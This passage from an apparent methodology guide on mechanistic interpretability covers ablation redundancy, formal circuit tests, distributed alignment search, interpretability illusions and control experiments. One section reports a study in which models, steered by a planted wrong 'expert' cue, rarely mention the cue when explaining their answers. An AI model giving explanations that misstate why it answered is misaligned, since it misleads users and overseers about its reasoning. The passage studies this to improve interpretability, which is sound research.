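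Redundancy can also make an important component look irrelevant. Backup heads, like those in the two-names circuit, can take over from an ablated head. According to Makou and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the Hydra effect, also known as self-repair. An experimenter who ablates one head and sees little change can't tell whether the head contributed little or another head took over.

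Ablating two heads together can reveal this. Take two heads in the restaurant-review model, A and a later head B. The numbers are invented.

| Heads ablated | Logit difference | Fall from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| A | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If the effects of the two ablations simply added up, removing both heads would lower the logit difference by 0.3. The excess is the interaction:

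interaction = fall(A and B) − fall(A) − fall(B) = 2.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.2

An interaction this large suggests that either head can largely make up for the loss of the other, but it does not show how. B may become more active when A is missing, which is called self-repair. Or both heads may always supply the same information to a later component that needs only one copy.

The experimenter can distinguish these by ablating A while holding B at its activation from the intact run. If B normally compensates by changing its output, it now can't, and the logit difference will fall well below 2.8. If the logit difference stays near 2.8, the model can maintain it without A and without any change in B.

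Measuring accuracy can also make two independent heads look like each other's backups. Suppose heads A and B each contribute 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.0 and don't interact. Ablating either one leaves 1.0, so the answer is still right, but ablating both leaves −1.0, so the answer is wrong. The experimenter should measure the logit difference instead, and should also ablate A together with unrelated heads to check whether removing any two heads does this much damage.

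The heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. It takes less compute to ablate head A, see which later heads change their contribution, and test only those. However, this shortcut will miss heads that were already supplying the same information as A.

A difference between output measures can suggest redundancy. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) zeroed a group of heads in Pythia 1B and compared the effect with that of zeroing five random groups of the same size. On natural text, the logit of the correct token fell 52.5 standard deviations further than in the controls, but the loss (the model's prediction error) rose by only 1.95 standard deviations more. Xu attributes this to other pathways partly restoring what the heads had contributed.

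That may be so, but a simpler possibility is that the ablation lowered the logits of many tokens by similar amounts, which would hardly change their probabilities or the loss. Five controls also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, so the exact ratio between the two figures means little. To test the redundancy explanation, one could ablate the suspected pathway together with the original heads.

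### Formal tests of six published circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to make the standards for a circuit precise enough for statistical testing. They proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the whole model should outscore each other about equally often. If Δ is the circuit's score on an example minus the model's, the requirement is |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < 0.1.
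- Independence: once the experimenter has removed the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the intact model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

The tests covered six circuits from earlier work. Two were in transformers compiled from a known program, so the right circuit was known in advance. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

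| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: proportion of a given token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Synthetic: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Two names, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

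The two circuits in GPT-2 small failed every test. The team could also remove about half of the edges from the circuit for years, and about 20% from the one for names, with little effect on how well they matched the model. Yet both circuits matched the model better than random circuits with 90% of its edges, so they clearly capture something about how it works.

Failures and passes are both hard to interpret. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores lower than the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails, just as a useless one does. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test finds no significant departure from the ideal, which is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these two tests miss a real departure.

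The tests also don't establish uniqueness. The independence test comes closest, because an entirely separate second circuit would keep working after the experimenter removed the first. But circuits can overlap. Removing any one of Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, even though other circuits for the same model and task worked about as well as the one removed. The circuits probably share a core, so removing one disables the rest. A circuit can therefore be necessary as a whole even if many of its edges are replaceable. Minimality doesn't rule out alternatives either. If two edges carry the same information, a circuit with only the first and a circuit with only the second can both be minimal.

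### When the search can fit any algorithm

The tests above start from a circuit. When researchers start from an algorithm instead, the search for its variables can create another kind of non-uniqueness. Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps activations along learned directions, which amounts to rotating them into new coordinates and swapping some of those coordinates. Researchers call the function that translates between the two an alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction allows this map to be any reversible function in principle, not just a rotation.

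Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the definition trivial. Under their assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map matches the two perfectly. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible output can be reached from some activation in each layer. The proof also requires a countable set of inputs, which holds for text, and a network large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

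If the activations identify the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. For each combination of base and donor, it can make the swap produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, even if the network doesn't compute the algorithm's variables.

The team also trained such maps on the task with two names, using an algorithm with one internal variable that records whether the first or the second name is repeated. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy was 100% even in untrained Pythia models with random weights. The team measured this on held-out data, so testing on new pairs is essential but does not protect against an overly flexible map. With linear maps, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

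The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. On a different task, one algorithm stayed near 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear map.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that networks store variables linearly, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly. That makes linear maps a reasonable default, although researchers who mostly use linear tools would be slow to find a counterexample. Some small recurrent networks do store variables non-linearly.

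*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much the linear maps may stretch a vector. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every matched intervention does not show where each variable is represented. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own separate block of the network. Sutter and colleagues also discuss remedies from research on probes, such as measuring how much a map can memorise or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. They note that probing research never settled how to balance accuracy against complexity.

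*Parasite Features* (2026) found that even linear maps can imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features. In one case, the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter maps that only rotate the activations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, so a score may be low because the map is too simple or high because it is too flexible.

Anyone who reports a high interchange accuracy should run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores about as well, the score is no evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.

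### Which claims survive a second circuit

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. This reply is right for claims of sufficiency. If three heads reproduce the model's answers on negated reviews with everything else ablated, they are still sufficient even if three other heads can do the same.

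Showing that a set of heads is sufficient for a task doesn't show that the model normally uses them, let alone that it uses no others. Ablating the rest of the network to test sufficiency may activate backup heads, so the circuit that passes could consist largely of heads that contribute little in the intact model. The experimenter also has to measure what the heads contribute in an ordinary run.

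The strongest claim is that the model uses this circuit and no other. Finding one sufficient circuit can't establish that, however well the circuit performs. This matters for some purposes, such as disabling a behaviour, which requires knowing every mechanism that can produce it, because blocking one may leave another working. Similarly, anyone predicting errors on unfamiliar reviews needs to know whether the alternative circuits still give the same answers on those reviews.

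Ruling out alternative circuits takes far more work than finding one that succeeds, as He and colleagues' tests on capital cities showed. They ruled out every pair of heads in a model, but a different set of three heads might still have worked as well as the three they found.

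## Does the effect depend on the variable named in the claim?

If patching the negation heads from "I did really love the food" into "I did not love the food" changes the answer to "positive", the heads may carry the negation, but it's also possible that any foreign activation would change the answer or that the heads matter for all text. If, instead of patching whole heads, the experimenter edits a direction that tracks negation, the model may not use that direction, and any similar edit might change the output just as much.

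In each case the effect is real, but it doesn't support the claim. To find out whether an effect depends on the variable named in the claim, the experimenter needs a control that resembles the intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about that variable. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) built such controls for three kinds of evidence. The experiment used a planted cause and separately measured its effect on the model's answers.

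### A planted cause

In the experiment, a language model explains an answer it has already given. The explanation is a new computation, which may draw on whatever produced the answer or may generate a plausible reason from the answer alone.

Each item is a multiple-choice question from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, preceded by a cue: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X is always a wrong option. Three models chose X on about 22% of the 2,116 questions without the cue, and adding it raised that share by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models attributed them to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. These low rates don't settle the question, because the cue could influence an explanation that never mentions it.

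To examine the models' internals, Eftekharizadeh gave each model the cued question, the answer X and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". A second prompt was identical except that the expert named another wrong option, X′. The answer stayed X in both, so only the explanation could change. The main measure is the shift in the probabilities of the explanation's first token, as a percentage of the shift from changing the expert's choice from X to X′ in the prompt.

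### Components and donors

The first kind of evidence is attribution, in which a few components account for most of an effect. In early work with a differently worded cue, 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random sets matched for size, layers and component types. For the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 on one group of items but 1.85 in a check on separate items, below the 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance. The ratio for the answer also fell from 2.85 to 1.28 when the experiment scored the whole sequence instead of one position, and a single randomly chosen component then reproduced 104% of the full effect. A short list of influential components may therefore contain only components that matter for any text.

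The second kind is transport, in which the experimenter copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explains it. The first attempt moved the output 19.4% as far as the full cue swap did, and a donor run in which the expert had named X′ moved it 18.9% as far. Nearly all the effect was the same whichever option the donor's cue named, so it is weak evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

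This happened because the comparison prompt left out the cue and was therefore shorter, so the patch put activations from the cue's tokens onto unrelated words. Eftekharizadeh replaced the missing cue with a neutral sentence of the same length, saying that the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". The difference between the two donors was then −0.2%, with a 95% interval from −4.1% to 2.2%. In a further check, a donor whose cue named a nonexistent option produced an effect ten times as large as the real cue's, with no sign that the named option mattered.

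### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The third kind of evidence is a direction from which the experimenter can read the variable. For question i, let dᵢ be the difference between the activations when the expert names X′ and when the expert names X. The method estimates a vector β for each option letter so that

dᵢ ≈ β(X′) − β(X)

The direction for a pair of options is the difference between their two vectors, rescaled to length 1. On questions not used for the fit, R² measures how well the predictions match:

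R² = 1 − Σ‖dᵢ − predicted dᵢ‖² / Σ‖dᵢ‖²

An R² of 0.95 means that the option letters account for 95% of the squared length of these differences. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the activation's component along the direction or replaced it with the value from the X′ run. Effects are given as percentages of the full cue swap's effect, with 95% intervals where these excluded zero. The fourth model was added after the other three.

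| Model | Rise in X answers (points) | R² | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 0.94 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.95 | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |

The cue affected the smaller Llama's answers less than half as much as the larger one's, but R² was almost the same. A direction can be easy to read because the cue is in the prompt and early layers copy it almost literally, and the method chose layer 2 or 3 in every model.

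Llama-3.2-3B has the largest effect. The experiment used two kinds of control direction, each drawn three times. One was random, drawn to match how activations at that point normally vary. The other came from the same fitting procedure, run after the option labels had been scrambled separately for each question.

| Direction erased in Llama-3.2-3B | Effect (% of cue swap) | Size of the edit, relative to the cue direction |
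|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the true labels | 0.28 | 1 |
| Random | −0.10, −0.03, −0.07 | about 1.9 |
| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.18, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.83 to 1.04 |

Erasing the cue direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing the random one, even though erasing the random one made a larger edit. An experimenter with only the random control would probably have reported that the explanation uses the cue. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of about the same size.

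The reason is how the two controls are constructed. A random direction can point along any variation in the activations, such as variation with the question's topic. The scrambled fit recombines the same measured differences dᵢ as the true fit, and all of them came from changing the option that the expert names. Both fitted directions therefore lie in the part of activation space that cue changes affect. Beating the random direction shows that this part matters more than others, but not that the particular option matters.

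For the same reason, scrambling may not remove the variable completely. There are at most seven options, so with an R² of 0.95 nearly all the differences lie in at most six dimensions, and so do the scrambled directions. Erasing a scrambled direction therefore probably removes some information about the cue as well. The result shows that most of the effect is not specific to the pair X and X′, but it does not show that this part of the effect is unrelated to the cue. The true direction also kept a small lead over the scrambled ones, and the interval for that lead excluded zero in two of the three draws.

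The problem is worse for a variable with only two values, like negation. Suppose that adding "not" to three sentences changes two entries of their activations by (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, 0). The average change is (5, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0). If scrambling swaps the labels of the third sentence and its negation, the third change becomes (−5, 0), and the new average of (5/3, 0) gives the same direction. The scrambled control would then reproduce the whole effect of a genuine negation direction. Anyone who uses scrambled labels should check how closely the scrambled direction matches the true one before drawing a conclusion.

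### The one result that passed

Eftekharizadeh had set three conditions in advance for a pass. The interval for the effect had to exclude zero, the upper end of the 95% interval for the control's share of the effect had to be below 50%, and the control's effect had to be no more than 10% of the effect of the full cue swap. The last condition was almost certain to be met, because no direction moved the output by even 1%.

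Only replacement in Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion, and it did so against both controls in all three draws. Its effect was 0.05% of the cue swap's, and the scrambled direction reproduced 16% to 23% of the replacement effect.

One of two other possible explanations for this pass is that the edits differed in size. Giving every direction length 1 does not make the edits equally large, because their size also depends on the activation. For example, erasing an activation of (3, 1) along (1, 0) removes 3, while erasing it along (0, 1) removes 1. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacement edits along the cue direction were nearly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random one. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, a scrambled edit as large as the cue's would have reproduced roughly 43% to 62% of the effect, which might well have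 failed the 50% rule. That proportionality is only an assumption, and Eftekharizadeh deliberately did not rescale the results after seeing them.

The second possibility is that the model's explanation depends on whether the cue agrees with the model's answer, not on which option the expert named. When the expert names X, the cue agrees with the answer being explained, and when the expert names X′, it contradicts that answer. Better controls for the intervention can't separate these two factors, because they change together in the prompts. Separating them would take a new set of prompts.

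### The controls as a procedure

For the restaurant-review model, the controls could look like this.

| Control | Use on the negation heads | Alternative explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the site first | Choose the heads or layer on one set of sentences, then test once on another | The site was the luckiest of many |
| Random components, matched in size | Patch equally many other heads from the same layers | The heads matter for all text |
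| Neutral donor | Patch from "I did not enjoy the soup", which is also negated, with every word in the same position | Any foreign or misaligned activation changes the answer |
| Scrambled labels | Refit the negation direction with shuffled labels, using the same code, layer and kind of edit | The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels |
| Audit of edit sizes | Measure how far each edit actually moved the activation | The real intervention was simply a bigger push |

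The first control is easy to neglect when an early result looks promising. On the items used to choose the design, erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.18%, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test items, the effect was −0.06% and indistinguishable from zero.

Random heads from the same layers may still be less important in general than the heads under test. A closer match would be heads whose removal changes the model's output on unrelated text by a similar amount.

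The experimenter should then report both the real effect and its difference from the control's effect, with an interval for that difference. None of these controls measures damage to other capabilities, which needs separate tests.

Random directions are still the most convenient control, but they are a weak one. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the outputs of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters react to small changes in different directions. Nearly all the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. A direction picked uniformly at random will mostly miss them. The outputs were only 37.6% more sensitive to directions found by linear probes than to random ones. This is one reason a variable can be easy to read from a direction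 that has little influence on the output.

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) pushed Qwen 3.5-2B's activations at layer 18 along a direction that separates English from Chinese text, which made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. Random pushes of the same size produced 2.7%. Disturbance alone is a poor explanation for a switch to fluent Chinese, so this is much stronger evidence than a probability change of a fraction of a percent. But the comparison doesn't show that the language labels picked out a better direction than the same procedure would have found with scrambled labels. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, random pushes also changed the language of some of the output, so the need for a stricter control varies from model to model.

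### When a patch opens an unused route

An effect can pass all these controls and still come from a pathway the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. It can arise when an experimenter patches along a single direction, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 2 for "I did not love the food" and −2 for "I did really love the food", but no later component uses it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. The second entry is 0 for both sentences, but later components add its value to the logit difference between "negative" and "positive". This direction is dormant, since it could affect the answer but normally doesn't vary. The rest of the model gives the negated sentence a logit difference of 1.5.

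Now the experimenter patches along u = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two. The activation's component along u is 2/√2 in the negated sentence and −2/√2 in the donor, so the patch adds (−4/√2) · u = (−2, −2). The activation changes from (2, 0) to (0, −2), and the answer flips.

| Patched from the donor | Activation | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | 1.5 | negative |
| First entry | (−2, 0) | 1.5 | negative |
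| Second entry | (2, 0) | 1.5 | negative |
| Both entries | (−2, 0) | 1.5 | negative |
| Direction u | (0, −2) | −0.5 | positive |

The first entry encodes whether the donor is negated, and the second produces the effect. A donor that is also negated would change nothing, so the effect does depend on negation. But neither sentence produces the activation (0, −2), and in an ordinary run these two entries contribute nothing to the answer.

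Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. DAS found a direction in the layer 8 MLP block that seemed to carry the position of the names, although earlier work had concluded that this block contributes almost nothing to the task. To test the direction, they removed the part that has no effect on the block's output and patched along the rest. They did the same with a direction in the residual stream, using the query weights of the three name mover heads to approximate what later components read. The figures show how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average gives the wrong name a higher logit, which is the aim of the patch.

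| Patch | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's. MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 internal activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its internal dimensions have no effect on what follows. The team found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions depend little on what the block has learned.

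The team recommends patching in the residual stream, which all information at a position must pass through, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it. They confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to the residual-stream direction. This direction also lies close to the one that most affects where the name mover heads attend.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several of the researchers who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such effects are facts about how networks work. Activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a good direction can have a large disconnected part and fail the test.

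Their example is a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three activations (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third activation clearly carries the signal. With an input of 1 and a donor input of 5, patching that activation changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part, the output rises by only 0.8, to 1.8, which is 20% of the original change.

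That figure depends on a scaling choice. What remains of the direction after the removal is shorter than length 1, and rescaling it, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. (Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite.) The test still fails with rescaling, because the supposedly illusory direction, which mixes the first two activations, also gives 5. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6, which is more than the good direction gives. The network has a single output, so removing the disconnected part turns every direction that affects the output into the same one. The test therefore can't distinguish a faithful direction from an illusory one in this network. The MLP block in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the problem does not occur there in the same form.

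Wu and colleagues' objection to the measure is stronger. The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one that moves the logit difference halfway is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. This argument is reasonable for a real signal, but it also means that their main example is a partial effect. They report a stronger example in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts, where patches did change the answers. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only transfer the donor's answer.

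The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than about the word "illusion". When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, and they also concluded that the block carries hardly any information about the names' position. They are right that patching along a mixed direction shows what the network would output in the resulting state, which could be useful to someone who wants to steer the model. But it is not evidence of how the model handles ordinary sentences, because they don't put the model in that state.

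### Why a failed control means "not established"

When an effect fails its control, the model may still use the variable. According to Eftekharizadeh, we can conclude only that this intervention, at this site and on this measure, has not established that it does.

In this experiment the stronger conclusion would be clearly wrong. Every result is measured relative to the shift in the explanation's first token when the expert names X′ instead of X, and that shift occurs because changing the cue changes the explanation's computation. The experiment doesn't establish how the cue affects the explanation, or whether the computation responds to the option itself or to its agreement with the answer. The direction experiments edited one position in one layer and left the cue's words in the prompt, where later tokens could attend to them directly. The model might also encode the cue non-linearly or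 across several positions.

The estimates are also imprecise compared with the effects being measured. The transport experiment could not rule out a cue-specific effect of about 2% of the full swap, which is about seven times the largest effect of any cue direction. Context adds uncertainty too. Shafran and Geva found that interventions do little for words to which the model already assigns very low probability, and that the same direction can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. A negation direction that has no effect on restaurant reviews might therefore have one on film reviews.

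A failed control is not enough to show that the negation heads do *not* carry negation. Researchers making that claim should also state the smallest effect that would matter, collect enough sentences for the interval to exclude it, and show that the same method can detect negation somewhere, for instance by patching the residual stream at the word "not". Even then, the claim covers only those heads and the kinds of sentence and edit tested.

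## Using behavioural tests to check that an intervention is specific

Controls such as scrambled labels can show that an effect depends on negation, but they do not test whether ablating the same heads also makes the restaurant-review model get its verbs wrong. To find out, an experimenter can run a checklist on the model before and after ablating the heads and compare how far each score falls.

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) looks for negation heads in GPT-2 small. Its workflow scores the model's response to negation, patches layers and heads, ablates and restores the most influential heads, and then tries other forms of negation. This tests negation thoroughly, but the workflow lists no test of what else those heads might do.

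### The procedure

1. Choose the capabilities and write the test items before measuring any effect. Select the heads on other sentences.
2. Run every test on the intact model and save each answer and logit difference. Drop any capability the model doesn't have, since no ablation can remove it.
3. Ablate the heads and run the same items again, with the same prompts and scoring.
4. Repeat step 3 with many random sets of heads from the same layers, and check that they disturb the model about as much.
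5. Compare the fall in the target score with the falls in the other scores, and with the falls that the random sets cause.

Mean ablation needs extra care in step 3. If the experimenter replaces the heads' output with its average over restaurant reviews, the model may do worse on a sentence about cabinets just because that average is unlike the heads' usual output on such sentences. Each test should use an average over the kind of sentence it tests.

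The checklist needs at least these four kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Example | Expected result if the heads handle negation and little else |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "The food was not good" | The score falls |
| Reworded target | "I never enjoyed the food" | The score falls about as much |
| Matched negative | "The food was not only good but cheap" | Nothing changes |
| Unrelated capability | "The keys to the cabinet" → "are" | Nothing changes |

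A matched negative is a text that contains a word usually associated with a particular meaning but doesn't express that meaning. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) calls for hard negatives of this kind before researchers assign a meaning to a feature.

Accuracy is a poor measure for the matched negative. Suppose the heads push the answer towards "negative" whenever "not" appears, and other components cancel the push if "only" follows. Ablating the heads removes the push, so the model still labels "not only good but cheap" as positive and accuracy stays the same. The logit difference would show the problem. If ablation moves it towards "positive" by 4.0 on "The food was not good" and by 3.8 on the matched negative (invented numbers), the heads respond to the word almost regardless of what it means.

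The target test also needs sentences with different right answers, or an ablation that makes the model answer "positive" to everything will look like a loss of negation. A contrast set of four items separates the two:

| Item | Right answer | Model that ignores "not" | Model that always answers "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food was good" | positive | positive | positive |
| "The food was not good" | negative | positive | positive |
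| "The food was bad" | negative | negative | positive |
| "The food was not bad" | positive | negative | positive |

Both damaged models get two of the four items right, and both have a contrast consistency of zero. Only the answers to the individual items distinguish them, so the experimenter should report results by type of item.

*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence that combining matched test items with controlled interventions prevents false claims. Cao and Wang trained small T5 models to turn sentences into logical forms and tested them on sets of seven matched sentences, some of which swap who does what to whom. In their protocol, an intervention counts as evidence only if it beats matched controls, leaves the activations realistic, and affects the particular items the explanation predicts.

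They applied the protocol to 41 cases in which they knew whether the representation was a cause of the output. In 34 of them, it was not. Treating every decodable signal as a cause produced 13 false claims, interventions without the extra checks produced 7, and the full protocol produced 1. The full protocol identified all seven real causes, though it was inconclusive in 6 of the 41 cases. With only seven real causes to find, a protocol that identifies just two-thirds of real causes would still find them all about 6% of the time.

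### A worked example

Suppose a search has produced two candidate sets of negation heads, A and B. The numbers in this example are invented. Each test question has two possible answers, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Capability | Intact (%) | A ablated (%) | Fall | B ablated (%) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 92 | 55 | 37 | 52 | 40 |
| Verb agreement | 96 | 94 | 2 | 66 | 30 |
| Coreference | 88 | 87 | 1 | 53 | 35 |
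| Antonyms | 85 | 70 | 15 | 51 | 34 |

An experimenter who tested only negation would choose B, because ablating it does more damage. The gap between the fall in the target score and the average fall in the others reverses the order:

gap(A) = 37 − (2 + 1 + 15)/3 = 37 − 6 = 31

gap(B) = 40 − (30 + 35 + 34)/3 = 40 − 33 = 7

Ablating B damages every capability on the list, so the result is not evidence that B has a special role in negation. A is a much better candidate, but ablating it also causes a 15-point fall on antonyms, which the average doesn't show. A's heads may deal with opposites in general, in which case "negation heads" is too narrow a name. The experimenter should therefore also report the gap between the fall on the target and the largest fall on any other row, which is 22 points for A and 5 for B.

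If ablating random sets of heads typically lowers each score by 3 to 5 points, A's falls of 2 and 1 are no more than any ablation of that size would cause, but the size of the ablation doesn't explain the 15-point fall on antonyms.

### Floors, unequal baselines and uncertainty

With B ablated, the model scores 53% on coreference and 51% on antonyms. Both scores are so close to chance that they could not fall much further, so the table may understate the damage. This floor could even account for B's remaining gap, because the negation score could fall 42 points before reaching chance, compared with 38 for coreference and 35 for antonyms.

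One remedy is to divide each drop in score by the gap between the intact model's score and chance. By this measure, ablating A removes 88% of the model's ability on negation and an average of 17% on the other tests. Ablating B removes 95% and 85%. The order stays the same here, but the measure becomes erratic for weak capabilities. If chance is 50% and the intact model scores 54%, a two-point drop counts as losing half the ability.

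*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a floor effect on arithmetic in GPT-2 and in the smaller DistilGPT2. If a model can't do arithmetic before the ablation, its score has no room to fall, so an unchanged score does not show that the ablation left arithmetic intact.

Strong capabilities can hide damage that flips no answers, so the experimenter should report logit differences for every row as well.

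The gap also needs a confidence interval. Let b be the share of items that ablation turns from right to wrong, and c the share it turns from wrong to right. The fall is b − c, and for n independent items its standard error is

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

With 200 items, b = 39% and c = 2%, A's fall of 37 points has a standard error of 3.7 points. If 2% to 4% of the answers in every row go from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 23 to 39 points for A and −2 to 16 points for B, so B may have no gap. If many items share a template, the true intervals are wider.

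These intervals don't cover the choice of capabilities. Had nobody thought of testing antonyms, A's gap would have been 35.5 instead of 31.

When comparing a targeted ablation with random ones, the difference between their effects is more reliable than the ratio. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that ablating one set of heads in the model OLMoE had 34 times the effect of matched random ablations. Across ten draws, the random ablations had an average effect of −0.5 points with a standard deviation of 5.1, giving a standard error of about 1.6. This average is too uncertain and too close to zero to be the denominator of a ratio. In a different model, the random ablations had no effect in any draw, which made the ratio infinite. The targeted ablation may well be specific in both cases, but the difference in points is the figure to report.

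The direction of an effect matters as well as its size. When Xu ablated one group of heads in OLMoE, the effect was 5.64 standard deviations from that of the random groups, but the ablation improved the model's predictions on the relevant text. The group therefore could not be the circuit that supports those predictions.

### Unit tests and specificity frontiers

*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns these precautions into what it calls mechanistic unit tests. A proposed mechanism has to pass four:

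- Its effect survives rewrites that don't change the meaning.
- The effect disappears on matched negatives.
- The intervention avoids off-target damage.
- It does better than cheap baselines with the same budget.

The last test is stricter than a comparison with random heads because it ablates the heads with the most attention on "not". If this works just as well as ablating the heads found by an elaborate circuit search, the search has added nothing.

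A specificity frontier plots the effect on the target against off-target damage as the strength of the intervention varies. The experimenter could multiply the output of the negation heads by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, for example. Results at a single strength can be misleading. Suppose that B at half strength lowers negation by 26 points and the other capabilities by an average of 8. The gap between the two effects is 18 points, compared with 7 at full strength, partly because no score has reached the floor yet. It is fairer to compare A and B at strengths that have the same effect on the target. If A can also lower negation by 26 points while lowering the other capabilities by an average of only 3, then A is more specific at that level too.

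The evidence for the method so far is a controlled case study and a small pilot on DistilGPT2, which showed that testing only the target can miss failures involving particular words and negation. This evidence is not enough to estimate how many published circuits would fail the tests.

### Double dissociation

Even a large gap may not mean that the ablation is specific to negation. Negation may be so fragile that almost any ablation harms it before it harms verb agreement. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries. If a patient has lost ability X and kept ability Y, X may just be the harder of the two. They therefore look for a second patient who has lost Y and kept X. The combination is called a double dissociation.

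The equivalent for a language model is to ablate the circuits for two capabilities one at a time, testing both capabilities after each ablation. The figures are again invented.

| Fall in score (points) | Negation heads ablated | Agreement heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 37 | 4 |
| Verb agreement | 2 | 30 |

If the two ablations differed only in how much general damage they did, the one that hurt negation more would also hurt agreement at least as much as the other did. In the table, it hurts agreement less, so fragility can't explain the whole pattern. The two sets of heads may still share some functions, since 4 and 2 are not zero.

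### Circuits for six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) crossed circuits and tasks on a larger scale, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the task with two names, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

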